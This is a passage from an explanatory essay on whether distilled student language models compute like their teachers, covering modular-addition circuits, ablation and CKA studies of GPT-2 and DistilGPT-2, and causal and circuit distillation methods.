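| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

The trained networks get around this weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. (With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite.)

A transformer with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it weighted all tokens equally, the network learned the pizza algorithm instead. Both networks were 100% accurate. When the researchers isolated each of the second network's main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. Which algorithm a network learned also depended on its width, and only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The researchers left a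 detailed analysis of the others to future work.

These networks learned from correct answers rather than from a teacher, so they don't show how often a student departs from its teacher's algorithm. They give the same answers, but their KL divergence is not zero because the pizza network's scores are lower when the two numbers are far apart.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by recording the output of that part of the network for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tries to explain how the network performs this step by treating the calculation as numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces.

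*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks implement two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. In one pizza network, a group of neurons responds strongly to roughly every fourth number. That group's response doesn't distinguish 8 from 12, but other groups have different spacings, and together their responses identify the answer. Clock networks do the same. Whether the two kinds of network share an algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

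### A machine that looks up every reply

For sums of two numbers that can each take 59 values, a table of 59 × 59 = 3,481 answers would match either network's answers without doing any addition. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined such a table for conversation. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly, for example as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a person types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

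The machine always responds sensibly, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its responses also matters. But he thinks an intelligent system could work differently from us. It would be chauvinism, he says, to deny that Martians were intelligent if they behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms.

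The machine could replace Aunt Bertha for anyone who wanted only an hour of typed conversation with her. Its table contains no replies beyond the first hour. Block acknowledges that the programmers would also have to revise the table periodically to keep it up to date with the news.

A real student can't work like this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A small student has to compute most of its answers by some more compact method, which may or may not be the teacher's.

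### Whether the steps matter when every output matches

Suppose a student gives the same probabilities as its teacher on every possible input, including the rarest requests and the most ingenious attempts to trick it. The argument for ignoring its internal computation is that users see only its outputs, which would have the same effects as the teacher's.

This seems right for someone who only uses the finished model. Developers and operators do more with a model than read its outputs, though.

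Some of their tools read or edit the model's internal values. An operator's monitor might detect signs of harmful advice in the teacher's internal values before the teacher writes anything, but those signs may not exist in a student that computes its answers differently. The same edit can also have different effects. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the six strongest components of each network's representation of the numbers, the clock network still got every sum right, but the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

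Two models that start with identical outputs can produce different outputs after the same further training. Suppose that both compute the score $x_1 + x_2$. One stores the weight on $x_1$ as the single number 1, and the other stores it as the product of two numbers, 2 and 0.5. Both store the weight on $x_2$ as 1. Each model then takes one step of gradient descent, with a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.1, to raise its score from 2 towards 3 on the input (1, 1).

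| | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Score on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models before training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single number, after one step | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Product, after one step | 2.05 × 0.7 = 1.435 | 1.1 | 1.435 |

The two models were trained on the same example, but they now disagree on an input that neither was trained on. A company that updates its student later therefore can't assume that the updates will have the same effect as they would on the teacher.

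A model's internal computation also affects how much compute it takes to run. This is usually a reason to want the student's computation to differ from the teacher's, because a student that reproduced every step of its teacher would save little.

Reading and editing the models' internals gives stronger evidence that the student and teacher compute a function in the same way. But a monitor built for the teacher may not work on the student even if both use the same algorithm. The student could store the results of each step in different neurons, and the monitor would then need refitting. An operator who depends on such a monitor should test it on the student directly.

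### Evidence about untested inputs

No one can test a language model on every input, so in practice the internal computation might matter for another reason. If teacher and student work in the same way, it seems safer to assume that they will agree on inputs nobody has tried. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. On the tested inputs, the student goes through the same steps as the teacher.
2. On other inputs, it will still go through the same steps as the teacher.
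3. Models that go through the same steps give the same outputs.
4. So the student will agree with the teacher on the other inputs.

If "the same steps" means strong equivalence, then two models that follow the same steps give the same outputs by definition, because strong equivalence includes weak equivalence. Nobody could therefore fully establish strong equivalence without already knowing that the outputs match everywhere. Testers can only establish a looser match, in which the outputs may differ. For example, the clock and pizza networks follow the same steps at the level of the Chinese remainder theorem, but they produce different scores and respond differently to editing.

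Researchers can measure whether the steps match on the tested inputs, but a description of a circuit usually covers only part of what the network does. Even the pizza formula left nearly 1% of the variation in scores unexplained, in a network with only 3,481 possible inputs. A larger network has much more room for differences that the description misses.

The weakest premise is that the match will continue on other inputs. Take a teacher that returns $x$ and a student that returns

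$$x + 5\max(0,\, x-10)$$

The second term behaves like a common kind of artificial neuron that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. If every test uses a number up to 10, the extra neuron outputs zero and the rest of the student does exactly what the teacher does. At 12, the teacher returns 12 and the student returns 22. A circuit that both models share can also produce different results on new inputs if earlier layers in one model feed it different values.

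A tester could find the extra neuron, even while it was silent, by examining the student's weights as well as its activity, provided someone can explain what every part of the network does. Such an explanation may be feasible for a network that adds two numbers, but it is far harder for a large language model.

If a student and its teacher compute their answers by the same steps on tested inputs, that is still some evidence that they will agree on other inputs. Many students that would go wrong on new inputs probably already work differently from their teachers on familiar ones. For example, a student that recognises cows by the grass around them does so even on ordinary photographs, where its answers are right. The evidence is stronger when the new inputs use the same parts of the network as the tested ones.

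If two models compute a function in different steps, that is only weak evidence that their answers will differ. Insertion sort and merge sort always give the same output, and the clock and pizza networks give the same answer to every sum. But knowing the steps can help a tester decide which inputs to try. A tester who tried a single-circle pizza network only on numbers close together would find no errors, but one who knew that the network used midpoints would try numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

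## What has been found inside distilled students

Researchers have compared a few students with their teachers part by part. The pair they know best is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and DistilGPT-2, a student that Hugging Face distilled from it. GPT-2 has 12 layers and DistilGPT-2 has 6. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. GPT-2 therefore has 144 heads and DistilGPT-2 has 72. Both models are tiny by current standards, so researchers can test every part.

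### Ablation, patching and CKA

Consider the prompt "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2. Cup done in 3. Pen done in 4. Box done in". The right continuation is 5, and a tempting wrong one is 4, the last number in the prompt. Researchers measure a model's preference for the right answer by the difference between the two logits:

$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{wrong}}}$$

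A preference of 2 means the model gives 5 about 7.4 times the probability it gives 4. A negative preference means it gives 4 the higher probability.

To ablate a head, researchers replace its output with its average output on scrambled prompts, which removes whatever the head had computed about this particular prompt. If the preference falls from 4 to 1, the head mattered. If nothing changes, the head may be irrelevant, or another head may do the same job. (The spam filter had the same problem, since deleting one of two warning signs changed nothing.)

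Activation patching works in the opposite direction. Researchers run the model on a scrambled prompt (3, 1, 4, 2) and insert the output that one head produced on the original prompt. If the model prefers 5 again, that head's output carries information that the scrambling removed.

Researchers use CKA (centred kernel alignment) to compare whole layers of two models. They can't compare the activations number by number, because two networks may store the same information in different neurons. CKA instead compares how each model arranges a set of inputs. Let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the teacher's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, after subtracting the average activation, and let $L_{ij}$ be the same for the student. Then

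$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

It equals 1 when both models place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, whatever the overall scale.

The largest variations in the activations dominate the CKA score. Suppose the teacher's activations vary in two independent directions. The first encodes the subject of the text, with a standard deviation of 3, and the second encodes whose name should come next, with a standard deviation of 1. A student that keeps only the first direction has a CKA of 9/√(9² + 1²) = 0.994 with the teacher, despite lacking the information needed to choose the right name.

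In an extreme case of this, Han (2026, *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*) damaged language models and then restored their activations until the CKA with the originals was about 0.99 in every layer. The restored models' top answers still almost never agreed with the originals'. When Han matched the outputs instead, the top answers agreed 98% of the time, although the activations were no better aligned than before.

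### Continuing a number sequence

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 that continue number sequences like the one above. Over 100 prompts, GPT-2 had an average preference of 6.11 for the right number and DistilGPT-2 had 3.75, so both could do the task. Haskins and Adams ablated the parts one at a time and kept those whose removal reduced the model's preference by at least 20%. These parts alone preserved about 80% of the preference in each model. Ablating only these parts made both models slightly prefer the wrong number.

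They inferred each head's role from the tokens it attends to, then checked it with patching. Each loss below is a share of that model's own preference, and layer and head numbers start at zero.

| Role of the head | In the teacher | In the student | Teacher's loss without it | Student's loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects similar items | Layer 1, head 5 | None found | 28% | |
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
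| Moves them to the end of the prompt | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Finds the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |

The student kept three of the four roles. The head it dropped seems, despite its name, mainly to record the previous number. The student also appears to have merged two of the teacher's MLPs, 9 and 10, into its own MLP 4. The cosine similarities between the main directions of their activations were 0.63 and 0.69, where 1 would mean identical directions, and the right answer first emerges at these layers in both models. The student has no close counterpart to the teacher's MLP 8, which probably helped, because that MLP pushed the teacher towards repeating the last number.

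The student relies much more on single heads than the teacher does. Without the head that detects numbers, the teacher's preference for the right number falls to about 4.1, or odds of about 60 to 1, while the student's falls to about 0.5, or 1.6 to 1. The teacher seems to have a backup, since patching identified another head in layer 4 that carries some of the same information.

Haskins and Adams suggest that relying on single heads also makes the student less robust to unfamiliar inputs. The evidence for this is weaker, because heads aren't removed from a model in ordinary use. The closest test replaced the digits with words, such as "four, five, six, seven". GPT-2 still favored the next word over a repeat of the last one, with an average of 3.81, but DistilGPT-2 favored the repeat, at −1.64, even though the two models agree on the digits. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that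 reliance on single heads is the cause.

### The BERT and Llama pairs

Haskins and Adams repeated parts of the study on two other pairs. The first was BERT and DistilBERT, which read text in both directions and have 12 and 6 layers respectively. Ablating the head that detects numbers removed 7% of BERT's preference and all of DistilBERT's. The student's version of this head attends only to the previous number, while the teacher's attends to all earlier ones. As in the GPT-2 pair, the student had no head for detecting similar items.

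In one contrary result, ablating BERT's last MLP reduced its preference by 77%, but ablating the matching part of DistilBERT reduced its preference by only 5%, even though the two parts' activations had a cosine similarity of 0.93. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee that both models use them in the same way. Both models were poor at the task, however, with preferences of only 1.17 and 0.49.

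The second pair was Llama-3.1-8B and the 4-billion-parameter Minitron. Minitron's developers removed half of Llama's 32 layers and then distilled the original model into what was left. Haskins and Adams did not map these models' circuits, which would have been far more complex. The pair is still useful because the student was slightly better than the teacher, with a preference of 4.87 against 4.18. Ablating one component reduced the student's preference by 2.2% on average and the teacher's by 0.84%. The reduction was at least 20% for eight of the student's components and two of the teacher's.

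Some of this difference may come from the student's smaller size. If a model with half as many components spreads the same total reliance over them, the average per component doubles. Doubling the teacher's 0.84% gives 1.68%, which is within the 95% interval for the student's average, 1.58% to 2.93%. None of the comparisons includes a model of the student's size trained without a teacher, so they can't separate the effect of distillation from that of having fewer components.

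### Testing the alignment score

Because mapping circuits by hand is slow, Haskins and Adams also propose a score that a program can compute. The program ablates each component $c$ and records how far the model's preference falls, counting any rise as zero. It divides this by the largest fall in the same model, which gives the component an influence $I$ between 0 and 1. It then matches each of the teacher's heads and MLPs with the student's most similar one, and writes $S$ for their similarity. Several teacher components may share a match. With $M$ as the set of matched pairs, the score is

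$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(c_T,\,c_S)\in M} S(c_T,c_S)\,\big(1-|I_T(c_T)-I_S(c_S)|\big)$$

A pair of models scores highly when components with similar activations also have similar influence. To check the measure, Haskins and Adams added random noise to DistilGPT-2's activations. The score fell as the noise grew and levelled off at about 0.2.

They also tested a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", a model should answer "Anna", and the wrong answer is "Tom". The preferences below follow by arithmetic from the average and the difference that they report for each pair:

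| Task | Teacher and student | Teacher's preference | Student's preference | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequence | Llama, Minitron | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.98 |
| Number sequence | GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.95 |
| Word sequence | GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.94 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.92 |
| Indirect object | BERT, DistilBERT | 3.15 | 1.35 | 0.88 |
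| Number sequence | GPT-2, DistilBERT (mismatched) | 6.12 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

DistilGPT-2 scores 0.92 on indirect objects although it prefers the wrong name. DistilBERT, which prefers the right one, scores only 0.88. (On a separate sample of 100 prompts, DistilGPT-2's preference was −0.29, which is still negative.)

This can happen because the formula divides by the largest fall, which removes any information about how strong the model's preference is, or even whether it is positive. A model that prefers the wrong name still has a component whose removal strengthens that preference the most, and that component gets an influence of 1.

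The score can also be high when the student has lost every component that matters for a task, because the score is a plain average over all the teacher's components, most of which do little for any one task. When neither component in a pair has any influence, the pair contributes its similarity $S$, which tends to be high because the program picked the most similar partner available. Suppose that 6 of GPT-2's 156 components do the whole task and have no counterpart in the student, so $S = 0$ for each. If the other 150 have no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95, the score is 150 × 0.95 / 156 = 0.91.

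The useful part of the scale may be narrow, because the mismatched pair of GPT-2 and DistilBERT still scores 0.77, even though DistilBERT was never GPT-2's student, processes text differently and slightly prefers the wrong number. Haskins and Adams reasonably point out that every true pair scores higher, but 0.77 is a better point of comparison for 0.92 than zero. A better baseline would be a model with DistilGPT-2's size and architecture that had learned without GPT-2, like the unrelated student that Stanton and colleagues used as a baseline for agreement.

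The ranking of pairs seems more reliable than their scores. When Haskins and Adams varied how they calculated influence and matched components, the GPT-2 pair's score on number sequences ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, but the order of the three true pairs never changed. They recommend using the score to choose between students that already perform about equally well, which avoids comparing a student that can do the task with one that can't. They also suggest matching only the most influential components to save computation, which should reduce the problem with idle components.

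### One circuit lost and another kept

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) studied GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on two tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 other researchers had already mapped. On 1,000 indirect-object prompts, GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time, while DistilGPT-2 did so only 35.2% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The student's average preference was −0.47, close to the figure from Haskins and Adams. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that the student favours the name it has seen more often, as with "Tom" in the example, which appears twice while "Anna" appears once.

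GPT-2 solves this task with a chain of heads that ends with name movers, which copy the right name to the end of the prompt. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for student heads that do the same. Some had attention patterns that correlated with the teacher's at up to 0.78, but none favoured the right name over the repeated one as the teacher's heads do. Haskins and Adams had found a loose match in the student's last layer, with much weaker attention to the right name. Both studies suggest that the name-copying step is missing from the student or too weak to work.

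In the second task, greater-than, a model should continue "The siege lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with any two-digit number above 32. GPT-2 gave these endings a total probability of 0.855 on average, and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750, or 87.7% of the teacher's figure. Head 1 in GPT-2's layer 9 is one of the heads that compare the years. Head 1 in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 has nearly the same attention patterns, with an average correlation of 0.945. Patching also showed that two earlier heads, which encode the starting year, matter in both models. Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not verify the full chain from these heads to the answer.

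The paper describes the comparison head as having moved from layer 9 to layer 4, and suggests that a circuit survives distillation if its essential steps fit within the student's depth. There is a simpler explanation for the head's position. DistilGPT-2's developers initialized the model with every other layer of GPT-2 before training it, so the head may have been in layer 4 from the start.

The head numbers support this explanation. In the number-sequence task, all three heads that Haskins and Adams matched have the same number in both models (4, 11 and 1), although their layers differ. Random matching among the 12 heads in a layer would produce this once in 1,728 times. Both studies also independently found a match between the teacher's layer 9 and the student's layer 4, on different tasks. Layers 4, 7 and 9 of the teacher probably became layers 2, 3 and 4 of the student. Two of GPT-2's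 name movers are also in layer 9, so the student may have started with copies of them but without some of the heads that feed them.

The average CKA between the two models is 0.92, even though the student has lost the ability to identify indirect objects. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured CKA on 1,000 simple stories rather than on the prompts for either task, and a model can predict most words in a story without working out who gave what to whom. CKA also varied by layer, from 0.9998 in the early layers, where the student probably still resembles the layers it started from, to 0.79 in the late ones. These figures compare layers at the same relative depth, so the student's last layer is paired with the teacher's last. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka paired layers by number instead, the average was 0.75.

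### A different circuit or a missing ability

To show that a student computes something differently from its teacher, researchers need a task that both can do. DistilGPT-2 gets the wrong answer on indirect objects and word sequences, so its lack of the teacher's circuit may only be a more detailed description of that failure. The student is also weaker in general. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 52% higher than the teacher's on the simple stories.

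DistilGPT-2 seems to use a smaller version of the teacher's circuit on the tasks where it succeeds, number sequences and greater-than. None of these studies found a student that reaches its teacher's answers by a clearly different algorithm, in the way that the clock and pizza networks differ from each other. This may be because DistilGPT-2 and Minitron both started with layers from their teachers. A student that starts from random weights, or has a different architecture, might well learn a different algorithm.

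The methods also make such a student harder to recognise. Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched the student for parts of a circuit already known from the teacher, and they acknowledge that they could have missed another way of solving the task. The tasks are also few and very simple. Haskins and Adams did test the Llama pair on factual questions, where ablations again reduced the student's performance more than the teacher's, but they did not identify what each part does.

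### Features in distilled reasoning models

More recent students are much larger and learn from text that the teacher writes. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, wrote the training text for several students built from existing Qwen models, known as their base models. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, examined three of these students, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They compared each student with its base model rather than with DeepSeek-R1, so their results show what distillation changed but not whether the student works like its teacher.

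They trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of two models with a shared list of features. A feature is a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as the model doubting its last step. The crosscoder gives each feature one vector for the base model and another for the student. If $r$ is the length of the student's vector divided by the length of the base model's, then

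$$\text{normalised relative norm} = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

A feature equally strong in both models gets 0.5, and one that exists only in the student gets a value close to 1.

Most of the 32,768 features had values near 0.5. Those strongest in the student included features for checking a calculation and for self-correction, which often begins with the word "wait". Baek and Tegmark switched off features that were stronger in the student and often active at words such as "wait" and "therefore". This made the student much less likely to write those words and had little effect on the base model. Strengthening a single feature could make a student deliberate at length over 5 − 1, and strengthening another made its reasoning shorter and more direct.

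These features may not be as new as they seem. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* reports that when a Llama-based student goes back to correct an earlier step, it relies partly on a direction already present in the base model. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that many supposed reasoning features respond to a few cue words, even in text without reasoning. For example, a feature that is active at "wait" could represent either doubt or just the word itself.

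*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) mapped circuits in the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter students. About two-thirds of the heads in the base model's circuits stayed active after distillation, and many new heads joined them. Ablating some of the new heads lowered the smaller student's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, but raised the larger student's from 40.0% to 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these changes are one problem lost and four gained. Such small changes don't clearly show that the new heads are responsible for the students' reasoning.

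Kim and colleagues came closer to linking a student's internal changes to its teacher. They blended the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that gives short answers, and used several of these blends to teach students with at most about a billion parameters. Distillation's changes to the students' weights differed most at the blend where the teacher stopped deliberating. Students of the deliberating teachers shared a set of directions in these changes, and removing them cut words such as "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of their former frequency. But in many cases, removing random directions of the same size worked nearly as well. The teachers' solutions also became much shorter at the same point, so the shared directions may partly reflect length rather than reasoning. Kim and colleagues compared students with one another, so their results don't show whether the teachers store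 this behaviour in a similar way.

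## Training a student to compute as the teacher does

Most of the students described so far learned only from their teachers' outputs, so any resemblance between a student's internal computations and its teacher's was a by-product. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's internal computations.

### Matching hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next for each token. To match hidden states, the developer assigns a teacher layer $m(i)$ to each student layer $i$ and adds the distance between their states to the loss:

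$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \lambda\sum_i \big\|A_i h^S_i - h^T_{m(i)}\big\|^2$$

If the two models have different widths, the learned matrix $A_i$ converts the student's hidden states to the teacher's dimensions. *RAPID* (2026) describes training a student to match these states as step-by-step guidance on how to reach the final answer. Such training often raises accuracy. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), students with 9 to 24 layers copied from Qwen3-8B did 2–3% better on a common-sense test when their training also matched hidden states.

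If the gain came from learning the teacher's steps, matching the layers in the wrong order should remove it. Yu, Wen and Mou (2025), in *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, tried this with three-layer students of a 12-layer BERT. These are their accuracies on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, where the teacher scored 84.5%:

| Teacher layers that the student matched | Student started from random weights | Student started from the teacher's weights |
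|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Evenly spaced, in order | 72.5% | 79.7% |
| The same layers in reverse | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| The same layers in random order | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| The middle layer only | 74.0% | 79.4% |

Matching the student's layers to the teacher's in reverse order kept most of the gain from hidden-state matching. To explain this, Yu and colleagues measured angles and found that the teacher's layers all lie in roughly the same direction from the student's current state, so matching any of them moves the student the same way. A better score after hidden-state matching is therefore poor evidence that the student has learned the teacher's order of steps.

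Closely matched states can also be useless to the student. In *OPMD*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) converted a teacher's hidden states for use in a student and inserted them while the student solved competition mathematics problems. The insertion could severely disrupt the student's writing when they trained the conversion to minimise the distance between the two models' states, but it made the student considerably more accurate when they trained the conversion on the task instead.

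### Swapping one intermediate value

A student can match its teacher's hidden activations and still compute differently, as in this example adapted from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). A teacher adds three numbers by computing $x+y$ in one neuron, copying $z$ into another, and adding the two. A student has the same two neurons with the same values, but its output depends only on a third neuron, which computes $x+y+z$ directly. The loss is zero both for hidden-state matching on the first two neurons and for matching the outputs.

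An interchange intervention reveals the difference between the teacher and the student. We run the teacher on 4, 5 and 6 and save the value of its first neuron, which is 9. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the 3 in that neuron with the saved 9. The teacher adds 9 and 3 and returns 12. The student's first neuron also held a 9 for 4, 5 and 6, but making the same replacement in the student doesn't change its output.

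| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron on 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output on 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Output after replacing that 3 with 9 | 12 | 6 |

This is a form of activation patching, with the difference that a hypothesis about the algorithm predicts the exact output in advance. Let $C$ be the hypothesised algorithm, with an intermediate value $S = x+y$, and let $N$ be the network, with a location $\ell$ that supposedly holds that value. The hypothesis about $\ell$ is right if, for every base input $b$ and every source input $s$,

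$$C_{S\leftarrow s}(b) = N_{\ell\leftarrow s}(b)$$

where the arrow means "set to the value it has on input $s$". If this holds for each intermediate value in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes.

With three digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of inputs, so a tester could try every pair, but for a language model the tester can only try a sample. The match is also usually partial. Geiger and colleagues found that a BERT model with 88% accuracy on a set of logic problems followed parts of the logical procedure that generated the problems, while a weaker network with 46% accuracy did not. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses GPT-2 adding three numbers to illustrate the problems that partly faithful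 abstractions cause. The value being swapped may also be spread over many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a version of the swap that handles this by first re-expressing the activations in new coordinates.

### Distillation with swapped states

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turned the test into a training method, in which a network learns to respond to swaps as a given algorithm would. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, put the teacher in place of the algorithm. (This is Zhengxuan Wu, not the Wu of the domino experiments.) Their teacher was a 12-layer BERT, which fills in a missing word. Each training step adds the following to ordinary distillation:

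1. The program picks a student layer and the teacher layers assigned to it.
2. It runs both models on a source sentence, such as "The water ___ solid", and saves their hidden states at those layers for 30% of the tokens.
3. It runs both models on a base sentence, such as "I ate some ___", and overwrites the corresponding hidden states with the saved ones.
4. It compares the two models' probabilities for the missing word. In the paper's illustration, the teacher now predicts "pizza" and the student "salad".
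5. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Let $h$ be the chosen student states and $\Pi(h)$ the teacher states assigned to them. The extra loss is the usual cross-entropy, computed after the swap:

$$L_{\text{swap}} = -\sum_{x_1,\,x_2}\sum_j p_{\Pi(h)\leftarrow x_1}(j\mid x_2)\,\log q_{h\leftarrow x_1}(j\mid x_2)$$

The student can store information differently from the teacher, as long as replacing that information has the same effect in both models, because the loss doesn't compare their hidden states directly. In the addition example, the loss would penalize the student for returning 6 after the replacement when the teacher returns 12, even though their ordinary outputs and matched activations are the same.

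Wu, Geiger and colleagues compared students trained on the same text with and without swaps. A better student has lower perplexity and higher values on the other scores. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD tests whether a model can find answers in a passage.

| | 3 layers, standard | 3 layers, with swaps | 6 layers, standard | 6 layers, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
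| Perplexity | 29.5 | 24.9 | 15.7 | 13.6 |
| GLUE | 67.4 | 69.4 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 68.4 | 70.5 | 80.0 | 81.3 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they don't show why the swaps help. The six-layer student scored about the same on GLUE whether the swaps involved only the middle layer (76.7), two late layers (76.8) or all layers (76.7). A student trained with a deliberately wrong assignment of layers would have been a useful control, because the assignment mattered little in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The swaps also give the student extra examples of the teacher's behaviour at every step, which could help even if the student's internal computation stayed quite different from the teacher's.

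The results also omit the most relevant measurement, how often a trained student responds to new swaps as its teacher does. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses a similar loss to generate explanations of a classifier's decisions, claims that such training ensures the student mirrors the teacher's decision-making. That would follow if the student matched the teacher on every possible swap, but a lower perplexity doesn't measure how close the students in these results came to doing so.

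### Circuit distillation

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) trains a student on the attention heads that the teacher uses for one skill, whereas swapping in whole layers treats all of the teacher's computation alike. The teacher was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the students were the 1-billion and 3-billion versions.

Wadhwa and colleagues chose two skills whose circuits other researchers had already studied. In entity tracking, the model gets a text in which the keys are in Box C and the phone is in Box A, and has to output what Box C contains. In the theory-of-mind task, the text describes Sarah putting her book in a drawer and leaving, then Tom moving it to a shelf, and the model has to output where Sarah believes the book is. They first fine-tuned the teacher to improve it at each task, using arithmetic problems for entity tracking (earlier work had found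 that training on these strengthens the same circuit) and general instructions for theory of mind.

They then ablated the relevant heads in both models one at a time and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal had the most similar effect. Training used the teacher's answers plus a term for each pair, based on CKA, the measure of whether two sets of activations arrange the inputs alike:

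$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + 0.5\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big(1-\mathrm{CKA}\big)$$

Only the student's circuit heads changed, which were 11–15% of its heads. For the 3-billion-parameter student, the accuracies were:

| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 58% |
| Standard distillation, all weights | 78% | 63% |
| Circuit heads only, no CKA term | 77% | 62% |
| With CKA between randomly paired heads | 63% | 49% |
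| With CKA between whole layers | 79% | 63% |
| With CKA between paired heads | 82% | 65% |
| Teacher | 85% | 76% |

On entity tracking, circuit distillation closed most of the gap to the teacher. Random pairing left the student worse than before training, so the benefit of the CKA term depends on what it matches. The results were weaker on theory of mind, where the student remained 11 points below its teacher and its lead over whole-layer matching was not statistically significant. The smaller student improved from 68% to 77% on entity tracking, compared with 75% after standard distillation, and from 55% to 64% on theory of mind, compared with 60%.

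A model can reach these accuracies without a teacher. A 3-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned directly on the arithmetic problems scored 83% on entity tracking, and one fine-tuned directly on the instructions scored 66% on theory of mind. The case for circuit distillation therefore depends on whether it makes the student more like its teacher. Accuracy is weak evidence of that because, by the bounds given earlier, a teacher at 85% and a student at 82% could agree on anywhere from 67% to 97% of questions.

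### Tests of whether the circuit moved

Wadhwa and colleagues ran three tests to look for the teacher's circuit inside the smaller student, using entity-tracking prompts that the student had not seen in training.

The average CKA between paired heads was 0.37 before training. It rose to 0.41 after training on the teacher's answers alone, 0.45 with whole-layer matching and 0.71 with circuit distillation. CKA between the same student heads and other heads in the teacher's circuit stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The match therefore carries over to new prompts and is specific to the chosen pairs. But the loss rewards higher CKA, so a rise was expected.

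The next test measured attention in heads that fetch the answer by attending to the object in the box. In the three pairs where these heads were strongest, the student's heads put 37% of their attention on the right object before training, 44% after training on answers alone, and 56% after circuit distillation. The loss didn't directly reward attention to the right object, so this increase is better evidence than one the loss did reward, though it covers only three pairs.

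In the strongest test, which was causal, Wadhwa and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to the answer by replacing its direct contribution with one from a scrambled prompt. If the teacher's circuit had transferred, the student's most important heads should be paired with the teacher's most important heads. The rank correlation between the importance of paired heads rose from 0.18 before training to 0.55 after it, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. With only 34 pairs, each correlation is uncertain by 0.2 to 0.3. The researchers also report that 18 of the student's 20 most important heads belonged to the trained circuit, compared with 16 after training on answers alone, but all 20 had belonged to it before any training.

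Together these tests suggest that the student's heads became somewhat more like their partners in the teacher. None of the tests is an interchange intervention with a predicted result, so the heads may still pass on different information. Wadhwa and colleagues also didn't run these tests on the larger student or on theory of mind.

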